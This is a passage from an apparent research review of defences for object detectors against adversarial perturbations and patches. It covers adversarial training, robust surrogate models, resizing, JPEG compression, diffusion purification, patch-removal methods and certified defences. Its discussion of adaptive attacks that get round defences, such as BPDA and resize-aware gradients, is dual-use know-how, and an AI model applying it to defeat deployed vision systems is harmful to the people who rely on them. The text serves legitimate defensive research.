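| AdvTexture | DN-DETR | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| AdvCaT | Faster R-CNN | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| AdvCaT | FCOS | 0.1 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| AdvCaT | DN-DETR | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56.8 |

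Training on small perturbations gave DN-DETR no protection against either clothing pattern, although it helped both convolutional detectors. PBCAT helped all three. DN-DETR scored 38 points less than FCOS under AdvTexture but 31 points more under AdvCaT, though the two detectors had the same training settings. The layers after the backbone evidently can matter a lot under visible attacks, although they made little difference under small perturbations. The clothing tests used only 130 background images with a computer-generated person, so the exact figures may not hold more widely.

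Both parts of the training are necessary. Trained with patches alone, Faster R-CNN scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the weak global perturbation raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a DINO detector but studies how to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. It doesn't show whether DINO can withstand perturbations made after training.

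### Fine-tuning on ready-made attack images

The 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues includes a simpler kind of adversarial training. They generated attacked versions of the VOC2007 training images in advance, using one attack or a mixture for each set, and fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on them. The next table gives mAP for YOLOv3 at a threshold of 0.50. The number after EBAD is its budget in levels.

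| Fine-tuned on | Clean | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | EBAD, 30 | EBAD, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 22.4 | 19.3 | 18.1 |
| Clean VOC images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 23.3 | 32.7 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 57.7 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 64.8 |

A detector trained on the mixture resisted each attack nearly as well as one trained on that attack alone, and lost only 2.8 points on clean images. Winter and colleagues attribute the mixture's success to the attacks' different aims, since OSFD disrupts both boxes and labels while EBAD changes labels. Replacing some of the attacked images with clean ones reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. When they cut the share of attacked images from 100 to 25 percent in a set made with CAA, YOLOv3 gained 2.0 points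 on clean images but lost 30 under OSFD.

These scores look far better than the 32.2 mAP that Li and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN on the same test set, but the tests differ in a crucial way. Winter and colleagues write that they used "the same set of attacks" as in their main benchmark, and don't describe recomputing them on the fine-tuned detectors. Their results suggest that they reused the old images:

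- With the mixture, YOLOv3 scored 73.7 under a mild version of CAA and 73.5 under a mild EBAD, both above its clean score of 73.0. An attack recomputed on the defended detector should not improve its detections.
- OSFD images from YOLOv3 used to do much more damage to YOLOv3 than those from Faster R-CNN. After fine-tuning, the two sets were almost equally harmless, as one would expect if neither was computed on the new parameters.

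The results therefore show that a detector can learn to withstand known attacks on new photographs, but the experiments didn't test it against an attacker who computes new perturbations using the fine-tuned detector itself. RobustDet's collapse is a reason to be cautious about such scores.

The results also don't cover transformer detectors, because Winter and colleagues fine-tuned only YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Even between those two, the benefit varied. After fine-tuning on CAA images, YOLOv3 scored 53.0 mAP under the OSFD attack generated from YOLOv3, while Faster R-CNN scored only 38.2 under the same attack.

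### Robust models as surrogates

A robust model can also help an attacker. *Defense That Attacks*, published in December 2025, adversarially trained 36 classifiers, both convolutional networks and ViTs. It used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as victims, each in a standard and a robust version. The attack follows gradients averaged over darkened copies of the image, with a budget of 16 levels. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images. The relative losses are calculated from each victim's clean score.

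| Surrogate | Victim | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.9 | 58 |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3 | 26.6 | 66 |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3 | 48.1 | 25 |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3 | 13.2 | 80 |

Robust victim models resisted perturbations from standard surrogates well but were very vulnerable to those from other robust models. Testing them only with standard surrogates would therefore greatly overstate their safety. The attack budget was 16 levels, eight times the 2 levels used in training.

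Against standard victims, the advantage of a robust surrogate was smaller and depended on the pair. The advantage was clear when the surrogate was convolutional and the victim was a ViT. Perturbations from a standard DenseNet-121 reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy to 53.1 percent, compared with 34.6 percent for the robust version. Within one family, the standard surrogate could be more effective. Perturbations from a standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of the larger EfficientNet-B7 to 14.4 percent, compared with 22.9 percent for the robust version.

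The proposed explanation is that robust models rely on features such as an animal's head and legs, which many models share, while standard models rely more on fine texture. This explanation is tentative because the evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced a few predictions.

The experiments include no detectors, but Li and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between their robust detectors. The mAP of DN-DETR with a robust ResNet-50 fell from 49.1 to 33.9 on adversarial images generated against a Faster R-CNN that started from the same public backbone, about 70 percent of the drop from attacking DN-DETR directly. Images generated against a DN-DETR with a robust ConvNeXt-T lowered it slightly less, to 35.3. Sharing a backbone thus helped the attacker a little more than sharing an encoder-decoder. The comparison included no standard surrogates, so it is unknown whether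 robust detectors are better surrogates than standard ones.

### Attention attacks and attention regularisation

No published work appears to have tested an adversarially trained transformer detector against an attack on its attention. The robust versions of DN-DETR were tested against patches, clothing patterns and attacks on the detection loss. Jayasundara and colleagues attacked only detectors with standard training, and they leave defences "that make encoder attention robust" to future work.

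A robust backbone might already weaken attention corruption if the attack works mainly by ruining the backbone's features. Li and colleagues have released their trained detectors, so running the dispersion attack on their robust DN-DETR would be a fairly easy way to test this. That model's encoder was also adversarially trained, so a good result would not by itself show that the backbone provided the protection.

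Attention regularisation would address the encoder directly. In its simplest form, the developer would add a penalty to the training loss whenever a perturbation changes the attention scores:

L_det(x + δ) + λ · mean( (Z(x + δ) − Z(x))² ),

where L_det is the detection loss, Z contains the attention logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For dense attention, it would make sense to subtract each row's mean first. For deformable attention, the penalty would also have to cover the positions of the sampling points.

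Stable attention may not be enough, since a perturbation can still corrupt the value vectors. A fair test would recompute attacks on both the attention scores and the detection loss for the regularised detector, and compare that detector with one that has the same robust backbone but no attention penalty.

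## Image preprocessing, patch removal and certified defences

Adversarial training changes the detector's parameters. Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the detector unchanged and alters the image before detection to try to destroy the perturbation. Even resizing can do this. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG, which attacks a detector's own box and class loss, on DETR with a perturbation budget of 30 levels. DETR scored 80.3 mAP on the clean VOC2007 test images and 13.23 on the attacked ones. Resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions raised the score to 66.56.

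### Why resizing disrupts a perturbation

AFOG resizes each photograph before computing the perturbation. Suppose it enlarges a photograph from 500 by 375 pixels to 1067 by 800. Shrinking the attacked copy back leaves 22 percent as many pixels, each a weighted average of several old ones. If the attack has changed four neighbouring values by +30, −30, +30 and −30, averaging them in pairs cancels the changes, whereas a coarser pattern of +30, +30, −30 and −30 survives as +30 and −30. An attack that chooses the sign for each pixel separately doesn't favour the coarser pattern. DETR enlarges the photograph again before detection, but this can't restore the lost detail.

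The result is weak evidence of a defence because AFOG didn't take the extra resizing into account. Resizing is a linear operation R, so

R(x + δ) = R(x) + R(δ),

and if g is the gradient of the loss for the resized image, the gradient for δ is simply Rᵀg. An adaptive attacker can therefore compute the perturbation on the 500 by 375 photograph and treat the enlargement as the detector's first layer. This leaves about 560,000 values to change instead of 2.56 million, so the attack might do somewhat less damage. Winter and colleagues don't report a test of this version. However, OSFD includes random resizing in its optimisation, and in the same benchmark it cut DETR's mAP by about 90 percent.

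### Compression and purification

JPEG compression removes detail by rounding. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of patterns of different frequencies, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 16, a strength of 38 becomes 32. A perturbation that lowers the strength to 35 has no effect, because the result is still 32. But a perturbation that raises it to 41 changes the result to 48, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 16.

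Rounding also blocks the attacker's gradient, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A standard workaround, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), applies the real compression when running the detector but leaves it out when computing the gradient.

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, tested JPEG and other defences this way on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. They attacked each of 1,000 COCO images with a separately computed 100 by 100 pixel patch at a random position. The next table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50. Spatial smoothing filters small neighbourhoods of pixels, and local gradient smoothing acts only where pixel values change sharply.

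| Defence | Clean | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker accounts for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

JPEG compression recovered 22.8 points against an attacker who ignored it but only 3.6 against one who accounted for it, so a test without an adaptive attack can greatly overstate a defence's benefit. Both figures are for patches, whose pixels can take any value, so they don't show how JPEG performs against a whole-image perturbation of 8 levels.

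Generative purification replaces the fixed filter with a generative model trained on natural images. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then uses a pretrained diffusion model to remove it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes this as projecting the input back towards natural images. The noise obscures the fine pattern of the perturbation, and the model fills in plausible detail. Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation intact, while too much destroys image content. Losing content could be a particular problem for detecting small objects.

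Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) argue in *NADD* that existing purifiers are impractically slow and use too little noise to be very robust. Their method adds more noise and corrects the result to keep it close to the original. The main results for both DiffPure and NADD concern classifiers, so they don't show whether purification preserves box positions. An adaptive attacker can also compute gradients through the denoising steps and average them over several random draws, though this takes considerable computation.

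### Finding and removing patches

A patch can change pixels by any amount, but only in one region. A defence can therefore look for that region and cover it before running the detector. This would not help against a small perturbation spread over the whole image.

#### Learned segmentation

Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a small network, the segmenter, to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch. Liu and colleagues train it first on ready-made patches and then on new patches computed to fool the segmenter. This second stage doesn't involve the object detector.

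The segmenter may miss part of a patch, so a second step completes the shape. For a square patch of known size, SAC checks every position and covers each square that differs from the segmenter's output by at most a set fraction of the patch's area. If the fraction is 20 percent and the patch has 10,000 pixels, the segmenter can mislabel up to 2,000 pixels and SAC will still cover the whole patch. When the size is unknown, SAC tries several sizes. The guarantee doesn't limit how many pixels an attacker can make the segmenter mislabel.

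Training SAC's patch segmenter against attacks improved robustness most. Under the adaptive attack, Faster R-CNN scored 18.7 mAP when the segmenter was trained only on ready-made patches. Training it against attacks as well raised the score to 40.5, and completing the patch's shape raised it to 44.0. Liu and colleagues tested SAC on Faster R-CNN and SSD, but not on a transformer detector.

#### Entropy

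Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in a small window that have value i. A window of uniform sky has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 16 equally common values has 4. Patches tend to score high because the attacker packs a lot of variation into a small area. Jedi then uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, to fill out the shape of the suspicious region. Foliage or printed text can have high entropy too, so the threshold involves a compromise between missing patches and covering harmless parts of the image.

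#### Inconsistency with the surroundings

Patch-Agnostic Defense, introduced in *PAD* (2024), needs no training on patches. It looks for regions that are unrelated in content to the rest of the scene and differ in appearance from their immediate surroundings. SAM, a general segmentation model, outlines the candidate regions. In the paper's tests on Faster R-CNN, PAD located patches better than SAC and Jedi did.

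#### Results on a transformer detector

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested all three methods on 11 detectors, using 13 ways of making patches that hide people. One of the detectors, "DDETR", is a transformer, but it is unclear which one, because the name usually stands for Deformable DETR and the paper cites the original DETR.

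The next table gives average precision for people at a threshold of 0.50, averaged over the attacks, with the most damaging attack's result in brackets. It also includes DIFFender and NutNet, two defences that locate patches with generative models. DIFFender uses a diffusion model.

| Defence | Faster R-CNN | DDETR | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 4.6 | – |
| SAC | 65.8 (54.1) | 46.3 (20.6) | 0.04 s |
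| Jedi | 68.1 (57.7) | 37.8 (19.0) | 3.4 s |
| PAD | 80.1 (67.7) | 66.9 (53.7) | 32.1 s |
| DIFFender | 68.9 (56.3) | 36.8 (12.0) | 12.2 s |
| NutNet | 84.0 (75.1) | 66.6 (55.8) | 0.07 s |

Every method helped DDETR considerably, as expected, because these defences act on the image before it reaches the detector. But DDETR always scored lower than Faster R-CNN, by about 30 points with Jedi and DIFFender. The patches were trained separately for each detector, so those made for DDETR may have been harder for the defences to locate. Differences in clean accuracy could also contribute.

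PAD is accurate but very slow, and it performed worse on photographs of printed patches. Zheng and colleagues found that it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image, which hides them from the detector as an attack would.

Natural-looking patches are harder for SAC to find. Under one such attack, SAC lowered average precision by 0.01 points, while PAD raised it by 9.7. However, that attack was weak, leaving undefended detectors at an average precision of 73.5, compared with 33.9 for an ordinary printable patch. Making a patch look natural may therefore reduce the damage it does.

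Training data also limits SAC. Retraining the segmenter on the benchmark's more varied patches raised average precision on a clothing pattern called AdvCloak from 4.2 to 71.3, even though AdvCloak was not among the training patches.

#### Adaptive attacks on patch removal

SAC held up well in its own adaptive test, but Zheng and colleagues later found it easy to bypass, so its 44.0 mAP should not be taken as a lower limit. Liu and colleagues had computed a separate patch for each image, while Zheng and colleagues optimised patches to work across many images and encouraged them to be smooth. Smoother patches may look less like the noisy ones SAC was trained on, although their benchmark doesn't isolate this cause.

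PAD remained largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to SAM's complexity, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. But JPEG compression also blocks gradients, and BPDA gets around it, so a better approximation of SAM might weaken PAD in the same way.

Jedi was also relatively robust, and the proposed explanation is that lowering a patch's entropy makes it less effective. The discussion of these adaptive tests doesn't name the detector, so the tests can't confirm that any of the three defences withstands an adaptive attack on a transformer detector.

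The benchmark also doesn't test patches designed to draw the encoder's attention. Removing such a patch should help, since Lovisotto and colleagues recovered most of DETR's accuracy by restoring the one token it covered. The difficulty is finding the patch, especially when it is small and the attacker has also optimised it to evade the defence.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular result. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it does not cover attacks outside those limits.

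#### Median smoothing for small perturbations

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first certificate for object detectors. The method makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and runs the detector on all of them. For each box coordinate, it reports the median prediction.

The certificate limits the perturbation's L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. If this norm is below ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, the median for the attacked image must lie between two percentiles of the predictions for the clean image:

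Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose they put the left edge of the dog's box at 300 and 312 pixels. No perturbation within the limit can then move the median outside that range. (The actual bounds are slightly wider, to allow for the finite number of copies.) Chiang and colleagues calculate such a range for all four edges and certify the box if even the worst combination has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. The label must also stay the same throughout its range.

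The certified average precision of YOLOv3 on COCO was 4.2 percent under these conditions. Smoothing also lowered the detector's average precision on clean images from 48.7 to 31.9 percent, and it requires running the detector 2,000 times per image.

The certified L2 limit of 0.36 is much smaller than the usual attack budget. In a 416 by 416 image, changing every colour value by 8 levels (ε = 8/255) gives an L2 norm of about 22.6, or 63 times the limit. A perturbation at the limit, spread evenly, would change each value by about an eighth of a level. The certificate therefore does not cover the ε = 8/255 attacks that destroy DETR's detections.

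The proof treats the detector as a black box, so it also applies to transformer detectors, but how much the method can certify depends on the detector. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN reached certified scores of only 1.7 and 1.5 percent, although both were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing. Chiang and colleagues tested no transformer detector. One difficulty is matching boxes across noisy copies of an image when the number of boxes varies. DETR always has 100 outputs in a fixed order, which might make the matching easier.

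#### Masking for patches

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies that a patch cannot hide an object. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, covering one side and then the other, which makes 120 masked images. Unless the patch is too large, some of the masks cover it completely, so the detector's output on those images can't depend on what the attacker drew.

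ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from the masked images with those from the full image. An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a false box that absorbs a correct one. The certificate rules this out if

( τ · |b| − |b outside the object| ) / |object| > T,

where b is a box found on a patch-free masked image, |·| is area, τ is the overlap at which ObjectSeeker discards a duplicate, and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. Suppose b covers exactly half the dog and nothing else. With τ = 0.6, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so some final box is certain to cover more than 30 percent of the dog.

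ObjectSeeker, using a Mask R-CNN with a Swin-S backbone, certified 11.7 percent of objects in COCO against a patch placed anywhere on the object, and 34.9 percent against a patch far from it. These figures are for one square patch covering 1 percent of the image and a detector set to find 60 percent of objects on clean images. They also use T = 0, so a box with the right label counts even if it covers only a tiny part of the object. The certificate doesn't rule out false detections elsewhere.

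The older DetectorGuard scans the image with a robust classifier and raises an alert if it finds signs of an object that the detector missed. On the same Mask R-CNN, it certified 2.4 percent of objects against patches on the object, compared with 14.2 percent for ObjectSeeker. Both figures are for certificates that do not guarantee the label.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee, like that of median smoothing, doesn't depend on the detector's architecture, because even dense attention can't draw information from a patch that has been removed from the image. But Xiang and colleagues didn't test any DETR-type detectors, and the share of objects certified would depend on how well DETR works with much of the image covered.

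The standard certificate covers only one patch, so it doesn't apply to Alam and colleagues' attack on deformable attention, which uses a source patch and a target patch. Xiang and colleagues tested a two-patch extension that combines pairs of masks, with each patch covering 0.5 percent of the image. With the convolutional detector YOLOR on 200 VOC images, the extension certified 51.7 percent of objects against distant patches but only 5.1 percent against patches on the object.

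A certified defence already exists for transformers on a simpler task than detection, which is listing the object classes in an image without locating them. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) reports a certified average precision of 44.9 percent on this task, using a ViT on COCO.

### Combining convolutional and transformer detectors

Nazeri and colleagues suggest combining different detectors because their attacks on DETR transferred imperfectly to Faster R-CNN. The benefit depends on how the system combines the outputs. Suppose one detector finds 10 of the 100 objects in an attacked image and another finds 50. If the system accepts boxes from either detector, it finds 50 to 60 objects but also accepts every false box. If it accepts only boxes on which both detectors agree, it finds at most 10.

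In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, OSFD images made on YOLOv3 harmed YOLOv3 and DETR about equally, so DETR would have been a poor choice to combine with YOLOv3 in an ensemble. Under CAA, DETR lost far more of its score than the convolutional YOLOX, so YOLOX would have been a better choice. DINO-Swin-L lost the least under both attacks, but it was also the most accurate detector on clean images, so a fair test would compare the ensemble with DINO-Swin-L alone.

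An adaptive attacker could compute one perturbation on the combined losses of both detectors, much as CAA does with two convolutional ones, instead of relying on transfer. The two losses may partly conflict, so an ensemble could force the attacker to use a larger budget. Nazeri and colleagues don't test a combined system, and the transfer results alone can't show how much larger the budget would need to be.

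### The defences compared

| Defence | Threat covered | Detectors tested | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Whole-image perturbations | DETR, under AFOG | None reported |
| JPEG compression | Tested here on patches | Faster R-CNN | Yes; most of the benefit disappeared |
| Diffusion purification (DiffPure) | Whole-image perturbations | Mainly classifiers | Possible through the denoising steps; no detector result |
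| SAC | Patches | Eleven detectors, including DDETR | Yes; held in its own test, bypassed in a later one |
| Jedi | Patches | Eleven detectors, including DDETR | Yes; relatively robust, detector unnamed |
| PAD | Patches | Eleven detectors, including DDETR | Yes; largely unaffected, detector unnamed |
| Median smoothing | Any perturbation with L2 norm below 0.36 | YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN, Faster R-CNN | Covered by the proof |
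| ObjectSeeker | One patch that hides objects | YOLOR, Mask R-CNN with Swin-S | Covered by the proof |
| DetectorGuard | One patch that hides objects; raises an alert | YOLOR, Mask R-CNN with Swin-S | Covered by the proof |
| Mixed ensemble | Transferred perturbations | Members tested only separately | None |
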